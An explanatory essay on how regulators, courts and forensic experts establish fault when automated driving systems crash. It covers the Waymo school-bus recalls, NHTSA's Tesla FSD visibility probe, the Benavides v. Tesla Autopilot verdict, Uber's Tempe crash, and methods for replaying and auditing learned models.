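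Fault is less clear in other incidents. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, which is investigating, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, so the agency needs a standard of comparison, as it did for the X-car, before it can call the collision a failure.

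### How does anyone know the update worked?

An inspector can see whether a truck has new wheels, but can't tell from a retrained model's weights whether a car will now wait for a school bus. The only practical check is to see how the car performs, and the school-bus recall shows how hard that is.

NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in October 2025 after media reports of one incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, then wrote that it had recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses 19 times that school year. Five of those incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo announced a recall in December but maintained that its recent fixes were sufficient, and it refused the Texas authorities' request to stop driving in school districts (Axios,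 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, is looking into further incidents in Austin from January 2026.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had told the agency that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that quotes NHTSA's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents in the agency's earlier evaluation happened after that date. Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March.

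Neither figure is a good measure. Waymo's fleet has grown, and parents and school districts now watch for its cars, so the number of reported incidents could rise even if each car had become safer. Citations are a worse measure because they count only the violations that police write up, and they would fall in the summer anyway, when most schools are closed. The useful figure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car failed to remain stopped.

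Even with that figure, it takes a lot of driving to show that a rare failure has gone. If a car fails in a proportion p of its encounters, the chance that it gets through n encounters without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the cars fail in each bus encounter with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the cars now fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. It could get there faster by running the new software on recordings of old encounters, but good results on the recordings that engineers used to fix the problem don't show how the cars will handle new ones.

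Retraining can also make other behaviour worse, because the weights it changes may help the car recognise buses, trucks and traffic cones. Engineers call this a regression, and a regulator who checks only the behaviour named in the recall will miss it.

The interim remedies for standing water and construction zones are much easier to check. Anyone can verify that a taxi stays off the freeway without knowing anything about its model. Passengers lose some service, but it seems better to restrict the cars until there is good evidence for the update. Waymo's trouble with closed roads continued after the construction recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced two more recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles, one because they had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had not stayed stopped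 for police hand signals.

### Nine Teslas in fog, glare and dust

Most of what NHTSA knows about crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving comes from the companies. Since 2021 a standing order has required them to report certain crashes in which such a system was active at the time or shortly before. A report that the system was on doesn't show that it caused the crash, and the public often learns little else. Tesla reported that its system was on when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, but the details are redacted, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same complaint about three further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

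In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. Tesla had removed radar from the system in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, with additional software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that typically precedes a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

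By then NHTSA knew of nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

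NHTSA alleged that the system fails to detect when its visibility is lost and fails to warn the driver in time. If the agency had instead alleged that the cars crash too often in fog, it would have invited the X-car defence that any driver might crash in fog. The cars' logs and video can show whether and when a warning came, so NHTSA does not have to rely on drivers' impressions.

It is unclear whether nine is a "significant" number. It is about one for every 356,000 vehicles, a far lower rate than in the Wheels case. But most of those vehicles seldom drive themselves through fog or low sun, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla missed some crashes because of how it labelled its data. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. That will help, though the ideal figure would be miles driven with the system on when the cameras had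 very poor visibility.

The same letter shows what a regulator can ask about a learned model. NHTSA asked how much data Tesla had used to train and test its visibility software, and how many examples contained fog, glare or dust. It requested ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the software. It also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term common in the company's internal documents. For each update, it asked how much Tesla had expected crashes to fall and how much they actually fell as a result.

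NHTSA also asked for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, along with the threshold that separates them, which together show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose Tesla tests the software on 1,000 clips with blinding glare and 9,000 clear ones. At one threshold, it catches 900 of the glare clips and raises 450 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it raises only 90 false alarms but catches only 700 of the glare clips. Drivers dislike false alarms, so a company might choose the second setting and advertise it as an improvement.

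Tesla had until 12 August to respond. A company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The plaintiffs' experts in the Toyota cases had no comparable power to compel answers, and had to give advance notice to bring an analysis tool into a locked room.

Tesla's obvious defence is that it tells drivers to watch the road. Under the Wheels rule, that defence works only if drivers' inattention was unforeseeable. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. When someone asked about texting while the system drove, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back out of reach of the steering wheel. These posts could help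 NHTSA show that the inattention was foreseeable, as the picture of the camper helped show foreseeable misuse in the Wheels case.

Tesla accepted part of this reasoning in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autopilot system might not be enough to prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA also opened a query into the recall's software update, after cars that had received it crashed.

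A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2025), published in Chinese, reports that the investigation covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to act. In October 2026 the agency began to evaluate a petition about Tesla's own robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which included three video links. None of these steps is a finding that a defect exists.

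### What Toyota and Cruise admitted

In March 2014, five months after the Bookout verdict, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal case. That case had nothing to do with software, so the agreement does not confirm that the jury was right about the software.

Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud under a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant they would later drop the charge if the company kept its promises. Toyota admitted that it had misled customers about its floor mats and sticking pedals. After a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009, Toyota recalled cars for the floor mats and assured the public that it had dealt with the "root cause". By then the company knew that pedals could also stick, and that some models it had not recalled had similar trouble with mats. Toyota had planned to change the pedal design in the United States, but managers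 cancelled the change and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing.

Prosecutors could prove this from what Toyota's staff knew and what the company told people, without taking a position on Task X.

The second case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. This time engineers found the cause. Exponent, the consulting firm that had employed Toyota's software expert, investigated for Cruise and concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so moved the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour.

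In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under another deferred prosecution agreement. Its report to NHTSA had described the crash but left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge the company over the software. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports under the standing order.

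Besides collecting statistics, the standing order forces a company to commit to a written account soon after a crash. A company that lies in that account can be guilty of a crime, and emails, meeting notes and video are enough to prove it even if nobody ever understands the company's model. However, the penalties depend on the lie and who was deceived, and have little relation to the danger. An injured person must still sue to recover anything.

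Concealment cases also don't cover companies that are honest about a dangerous product or don't know it is dangerous. With a learned model, a company can easily be unaware of the danger. If the maker of the car that missed the stopped truck had never tested it on trucks at dusk, it would have had no bad results to hide, and prosecutors would have nothing to charge. NHTSA could still act, but only after enough such failures had occurred.

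## What has been proved in court about driving systems that learn from data?

Regulators can wait until a failure has happened often enough to count as a defect, but an injured person usually has to build a case on one crash. In August 2025, the federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a crash, although nobody had shown how the company's model turned camera images into decisions. Most of the plaintiffs' evidence was about choices people at Tesla had made in deploying the model, such as which roads drivers could use it on. Tesla has appealed.

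### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed while a human supervises. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

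Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which decided what the jury could hear. The parties in the Toyota cases disputed where the driver's foot had been, but in this case the car's logs had recorded it, and the driver, McGee, admitted that he had been looking down.

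The parties disagreed about what effect McGee's pressing the accelerator had on the system. Tesla said it had overridden the automatic braking. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot was still steering and should still have warned him or stopped the car. Bloom left that dispute to the jury.

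### Roads that Autopilot was not built for

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Tesla's manual said drivers should use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road has cross traffic, sharp curves and pedestrians, but Autopilot still operated there. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which blocks a feature based on the car's location.

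There was good evidence that Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot could be used. The car already used its location and the class of road to limit its speed. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot and chose not to. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended such a restriction to Tesla and five other carmakers, but Tesla did not respond.

Tesla relied on guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which leaves the driver to decide when to use driver assistance. Bloom pointed out that Tesla did not leave that decision entirely to the driver, since Autopilot would not run with a door open or a seatbelt unfastened.

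She also accepted evidence that at least two other carmakers had geofenced their systems by 2019. That count looks too high, because the plaintiffs listed both Cadillac and General Motors, which owns Cadillac. One of their experts named Ford, but Ford's comparable system did not reach customers until 2021. Tesla said that only General Motors could geofence its system at the time, and that General Motors' system needed more safeguards because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A single carmaker's example shows that geofencing was possible, but not that it was normal.

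This argument didn't require examining a learned model, though part of it concerned training. Mary Cummings, an expert on AI safety, cited a Tesla document according to which Tesla would label only barriers on or near highways for the vision system to recognise. She reasoned that if Tesla had not labelled the obstacles on other roads, Autopilot was effectively blind there. Bloom found this reasonable, but it doesn't fit the crash well, because the car did detect the Tahoe.

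### Twenty-three strikeouts

The plaintiffs' second theory was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel and gave warnings if it detected none. After three warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. But a driver could get it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive.

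McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he had Autopilot running again two and a half minutes after each one. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded all this, but the company had not restricted his use of Autopilot. The car detected his hands on the wheel in the last 20 seconds before the crash, which shows that hand detection is a poor measure of where a driver is looking. Cummings said that a camera pointed at his face would have worked better.

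Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, argued that suspending Autopilot for a week after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla sensibly replied that under a different rule McGee's strikeouts would have come on different days, so nobody can say whether Autopilot would have been off on 25 April. Bloom called this persuasive but let Moore testify, because an expert's opinion must be reliable but need not be certain. Moore also thought that the threat of a week without Autopilot would have made McGee more careful. He based this partly on informal conversations with other Tesla owners, which are weak evidence, but Tesla later introduced week-long suspensions.

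Causation was the harder problem for both theories. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Their case therefore depended on a guess about how McGee would have behaved without Autopilot. The guess is plausible, because a driver who has to steer will soon notice if he stops looking. Jurors can also judge it from their own driving, which they could not do with the claim that a bit had flipped in a Camry's memory.

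### The car detected the Tahoe

The theory that came closest to blaming the learned model was that Autopilot should have warned McGee or braked. The car's logs and video showed that it had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert but no recorded reason.

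The distances make this theory look fairly strong. Cummings said the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 48 metres, and the Tahoe was on the far side of the junction, so the car could have stopped in time if it had braked then. But Tesla had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. Moore himself listed the lighting, the angle of the Tahoe and the car's speed among the likely reasons it had not activated.

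Neither expert could say how the software should have turned a detection into braking. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed by itself. In the Toyota litigation, such a gap had kept experts from giving an opinion on causation, but Bloom held that an explanation was "unnecessary". Florida lets plaintiffs prove a design defect by the consumer-expectation test, so they only had to show that an ordinary buyer would have expected a warning or braking. This part of the case would be harder to win in the many states that have restricted that test. The geofencing theory would be more likely to succeed in those states, because General Motors was already selling the safer alternative.

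Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tried to show that no car of that model year would have done better. He tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at a track belonging to Exponent, the firm that had also worked for Toyota and Cruise. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph, because they differed too much from the crash. She admitted the night tests at about 60 mph, including one that recreated the junction using a black Tahoe, a stop sign and a flashing red light.

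Tests like these are reasonable evidence against the braking theory, although three cars are a small sample and Harrington left their driver assistance switched off. They don't address the claim that Autopilot should not have been available on that road.

### Warnings and promises

Tesla's manual contained several pages of warnings, which Bloom thought appeared accurate and clear. McGee never read them. In Florida that normally defeats a claim for failure to warn, because better wording would have made no difference. The claim survived because the plaintiffs also argued that the manual, available only electronically, was too hard to access. The messages on the car's main display were also of little help to Tesla, because they told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions, not warnings.

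Tesla also said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the better question was whether everyone knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot, given what Tesla had said about it. Tesla had said in an advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) wrongly thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself, which is a small share of drivers but still a lot of people.

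McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop for signs. He also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. There was no evidence that he had seen the advertisement, and he said Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase.

Bloom dismissed the claim for negligent misrepresentation because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. The jury still heard Tesla's promises as evidence of what consumers expected. Buyers can sue over the promises themselves, but in a class action by Tesla owners, the company argues that nobody has shown that every class member saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

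The only claim that depended on treating AI as legally new also failed. The plaintiffs suggested that a mistake in developing AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, and asked Bloom to wait because experts had not yet decided how to classify such mistakes. She called the argument "specious" because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's design. Her ruling goes against Geistfeld's fear that every crash by a learned model could become a manufacturing defect, but the argument might do better elsewhere with evidence to support it.

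| Claim | Main evidence | Did it require opening the model? | Bloom's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Manual, the car's location data, General Motors' system | No | Went to the jury |
| It did not keep drivers attentive | Logs of warnings and strikeouts | No | Went to the jury |
| It detected obstacles but did not act | Logs and video | No, only its outputs | Went to the jury |
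| Tesla's warnings were inadequate | Display messages, manual, McGee's testimony | No | Went to the jury |
| Tesla misrepresented Autopilot | Advertising and Musk's statements | No | Dismissed |
| An AI development error was a manufacturing defect | None | Probably | Dismissed |

### Who had the crash data?

The plaintiffs needed data from the car to support their braking theory, and they had trouble getting it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told them it did not have crucial data from the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the wrecked car. Tesla later said in court that a copy had been on its servers all along, but denied hiding it on purpose.

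The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol and cited this as a reason for punitive damages. Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages, but for other reasons.

Toyota's engine computer had kept no record of software faults, so Judge Selna could only call the absence of evidence inconclusive. In Benavides the record existed, and it was easiest to get from the company being sued. If the chip had been destroyed, the plaintiffs could still have used documents to argue about geofencing and warnings, but they would have had much less evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe and done nothing.

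### How $329 million became $243 million

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. These figures are shares of blame, not probabilities. Before dividing the blame, the jurors had to find it more likely than not that a defect in the car had helped cause the harm.

Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive. That leaves $129 million to compensate the victims. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation, so Tesla owes

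0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

Insurance Journal gives the two parts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Punitive damages punish Tesla alone, so McGee's share does not reduce them. The total is about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the trial, it asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, partly because it thought references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. She refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal quotes her as writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

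The jury's finding that the design was defective does not show which missing safeguard persuaded it. A juror could have blamed the lack of geofencing, the weak check on the driver's attention or the failure to brake.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that supports Tesla.

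The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known and possible when the maker built it. The Chamber says that geofencing, cameras that watch the driver and braking for objects outside the lane were not standard then, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind might hit it.

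The point about false braking is a good one, and jurors who have just heard about a death may give it too little weight. The claim that no car would have prevented the crash is less convincing. It may be true of emergency braking, but General Motors' system would not have steered on a road like this one, so McGee would have had to steer the car himself. He might still have reached for the phone, but the jury decided that question.

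The Chamber also warns that the verdict will discourage new safety features. It is right that Tesla would not have faced this claim if the car had no Autopilot, and some makers might drop a useful feature out of fear. A less drastic response would be to switch the feature off on roads where the manual says not to use it.

Tesla has a better chance of overturning the punitive damages. In car-defect cases, Florida allows them only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in *Tesla v. Banner*, another suit over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, seek punitive damages. The court said the evidence showed that Autopilot was state-of-the-art and met industry standards. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that the same reasoning applies to *Benavides*. It adds that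 Tesla kept improving its warnings and that the jury put most of the blame on McGee.

Bloom distinguished Banner because the court there had ruled at an earlier stage, with less evidence. Her case had evidence that the NTSB had warned Tesla, that another maker had avoided the danger and that Tesla could have done so too. Those differences are real, but the two cases concern much the same product in the same year, and a federal court applying Florida law normally follows the state's appeals courts unless it has good reason to think that Florida's Supreme Court would disagree.

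Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to apply that cap if it does not reverse the verdict, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. Washington Legal Foundation says that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here. Measured against Tesla's share of the compensation, the possible results are roughly these:

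| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded them | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| None | $0 | $43 million |

If the court instead compares the punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensation, they are only about one and a half times as large, and Florida's cap does not reduce them.

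### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla won two earlier trials in California. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said her Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. In October 2023 a Riverside jury considered a crash in which a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs said the car had steered itself off the road. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three.

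In both of those cases the plaintiffs said that the car had malfunctioned, as the Toyota drivers had. In Benavides, they said that Tesla had let people use a limited system in the wrong place. The second kind of claim is easier to prove, because the evidence is in manuals and memos and a jury can accept it without deciding what the software did in a particular second. But three trials are too few to show that this explains the different outcomes. Benavides and Angulo were also more sympathetic plaintiffs, since they were not in the car and had neither bought it nor ignored any warnings.

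Other cases never reached a verdict. Tesla settled just before trial with the family of a driver named Huang, who had hit a concrete barrier while playing a game on his phone, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). In 2026 it settled suits over the deaths of a pedestrian in Arizona and a driver named Mendoza, whose Tesla had hit a parked fire engine in California. Like the Toyota settlements, these did not establish whether the cars were defective.

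### Uber's test car in Tempe

The best technical account of a fatal crash involving a driving system partly learned from data comes from accident investigators, not a court. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary.

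The NTSB found that the car had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was plenty of time to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and kept changing the label. Each time the label changed, the program discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

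The software detected that a collision was coming about 1.2 seconds before impact. But the engineers had added a one-second delay before any hard braking because they worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The investigators found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had assessed the risks badly, supervised its test drivers too little and done too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It had earlier cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

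Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil jury judged its software. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced, with little explanation, that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The case against Vasquez was easier to make because a camera in the car had filmed her looking away. Uber's failures came from many people's decisions over many months, and no single decision may have looked criminal. The timing probably mattered too, because the NTSB did not publish its findings about the company until eight months after the prosecutor's announcement. A civil jury can divide blame between a driver and a company, as the Benavides jury did, but Arizona prosecuted only Vasquez, who had the least control over the design.

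### How much of the driving was learned?

None of these verdicts concerned a driving system that learned entirely from data. In 2019 Tesla used learned models mainly to recognise things such as lanes and vehicles in camera images, and hand-written code made most steering and braking decisions. Tesla replaced most of that code with a neural network in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024. All the crashes described here happened before then, including the two that led to the 2026 settlements.

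Uber's car was a similar mixture. Its changing labels came from software that recognised objects, but engineers had written the one-second delay and the rule for discarding Herzberg's path. The investigators could describe each of those choices in a sentence, and anyone can see why they were dangerous without knowing why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

Much of the Benavides case would work equally well against a fully learned system that a human must supervise. A plaintiff could still argue that the maker let people use it on unsuitable roads or did too little to keep them watching. The braking theory would be harder to prove. Tesla's software recognised objects in one step and decided how to respond in another, and the first step left a record, so the plaintiffs could argue that the car had detected the Tahoe and done nothing. A single network that turns camera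 images directly into steering and braking need not produce a list of detected objects. Unless its engineers had added one, an expert would need another way to find out whether the model had missed the Tahoe or had detected it and kept going.

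## What can an expert examine in a learned model in place of code?

An expert cannot find a faulty line of code in a learned model, but can still run the model again. Nobody could rerun the moment of Bookout's crash, because her Camry had saved nothing from the seconds before it. If the company has kept the exact model and the car has kept its camera recording, an expert can feed the recording back in, change one thing at a time and see whether the model would brake. This replay test is usually the best evidence an expert can get from a learned model. Evidence about why the model failed is much weaker, and an injured driver can rarely get either kind without the company's cooperation.

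### The exact model and a recording to run on it

As with source code, the expert first needs the version that was in the car at the time of the crash, and a maker can send new software to a whole fleet within weeks. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the model version, settings and context that produced it. Without this record, an outside investigator has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

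A hash, a short string computed from a file, can supply much of this record. In practice, it changes if even one weight changes. If the car logs its model's hash whenever it starts, and the company later hands over a file with the same hash, the expert has the weights the car was using. The expert also needs the code and settings that ran with them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep change logs for each new version, and that investigators who need deeper access get the same version and runtime environment as in the incident.

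Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. "White-box" access covers the weights and training data, "grey-box" access covers logs, settings and other records of the system in use, and "black-box" access covers only inputs and outputs. An injured person is limited by both access and time. The evidence that lasts longest, such as weights and training data, often explains the most, but it usually stays with the developer. Evidence closer to the event, such as the numbers in the car's processor as it approached the truck, disappears almost at once unless somebody has arranged to save it.

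### What the law makes carmakers record

American law does not require a crash recorder, but if a carmaker fits one, NHTSA's rules list what it must store. The list includes speed, accelerator position and brake use for the five seconds before a crash. A rule from December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for later vehicles. The list does not include camera images, the software version or the objects the software detected. A recorder that stored only the listed data could show that the car never braked for the stopped truck, but not that the model had given the truck a score of 0.3.

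UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without driver supervision. The EU and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The car must record the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and the record must identify the software version. China's mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497, took effect for new models in January 2026 and also requires data about the driving environment. Neither rule would help the driver in the truck example, because that car had only driver assistance.

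The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system worked. Providers must keep the logs and report serious incidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the Act applies in stages and does not define version attestation. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's separate vehicle rules.

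A full replay needs the raw camera images and the exact model, and most of these rules require much less. Companies can choose to save more. Tesla's car in Benavides, for example, had stored video of the crash. CLM's defence lawyer advises clients to log every decision, its inputs and the system's confidence, partly because plaintiffs have begun to argue that a system nobody can explain is defective for that reason alone. Plaintiffs could propose two alternative designs, a model that people can interpret or a better log. The usual defence to the first is that simpler models are often less accurate, which may well be true. That defence doesn't work against the log, because recording a decision doesn't make it less accurate.

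### Training data, test results and failure reports

An expert with access to the training data can draw a random sample of pictures that contain trucks, check the labels and count how many show a stopped truck at dusk. A few dozen such scenes among millions of pictures would suggest a cause. But a model can perform well on scenes that were rare in its training and despite some wrong labels, so the expert would still have to show that these flaws affected the braking.

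The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to retrain the model. Suppose the original fails on 300 of 1,000 test pictures, and a copy trained with more dusk scenes fails on 40. The expert has then found a cause and produced a safer design. Because training involves chance, the expert should train several copies each way to check that the difference isn't luck. Retraining a large model is expensive, and often only the company has the data and computers to do it.

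*D'BEAST* (2026) describes a way to rerun training for a much simpler driving program that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation, and each training step adjusts an entry. If the developers have logged every step, they can start from the original table and repeat the steps in order without those that followed a crash or another bad event. They can also keep those steps and remove only the penalty, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the crash ending the run. Repeating every step reproduces the trained table exactly, so the developers know the log is complete.

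Even this exact method is incomplete, because a program that had never learned from those crashes would have driven differently in later training and met situations that aren't in the old log. In a large network, a single training step can change millions of weights, and repeating every step would take about as much computation as training the model again. Researchers therefore use shortcuts that estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that for large models these estimates are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for outsiders to reproduce. They would treat the estimates as indicators, not as proof of causation.

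Test records are easier to interpret. They may show that the company knew its model missed trucks at dusk, or that it never checked. A high average score can hide such a failure, because a model that is right on 99% of 100,000 test pictures could still fail on all 500 that show a truck at dusk. The expert should also check whether the test pictures were too similar to the training pictures, such as neighbouring frames from the same video. If they were, the test score will overstate how well the car performs on the road.

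Reports of earlier failures are the best evidence of what the company knew and when, but they are a poor measure of how often the model fails, as with Waymo and the school buses.

### Running the crash again

The expert first runs the model on the unchanged recording. If the truck's score is 0.3 again, the expert probably has the right model and inputs. If it is 0.8, something is missing, and there is no point in going on until someone finds it.

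The expert then alters the recording. If removing the glare raises the score to 0.9 and moving the truck slightly makes no difference, glare was part of the cause. The altered images must stay realistic, because an editing flaw that no person would notice can change a learned model's output, and an opposing expert would look for such flaws first.

Replaying the unchanged recording may not give exactly the same result every time. Chips that do many sums at once can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, and camera frames can reach the model a few milliseconds earlier or later. These effects are usually small, but they could matter if the score was close to the threshold of 0.7. The expert should repeat the replay many times and report the spread of scores.

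The replay becomes less reliable once the car does something different from what it did on the road. If the car brakes in the replay, its cameras would have filmed everything after that from a different position, and the recording doesn't contain those images. This is a minor problem for the stopped truck. If the model first recognises the truck at 27 metres and the car needs about 20 to stop, an expert can tell from those distances, without the missing images, that the car could have stopped in time. The problem is bigger when other vehicles are moving.

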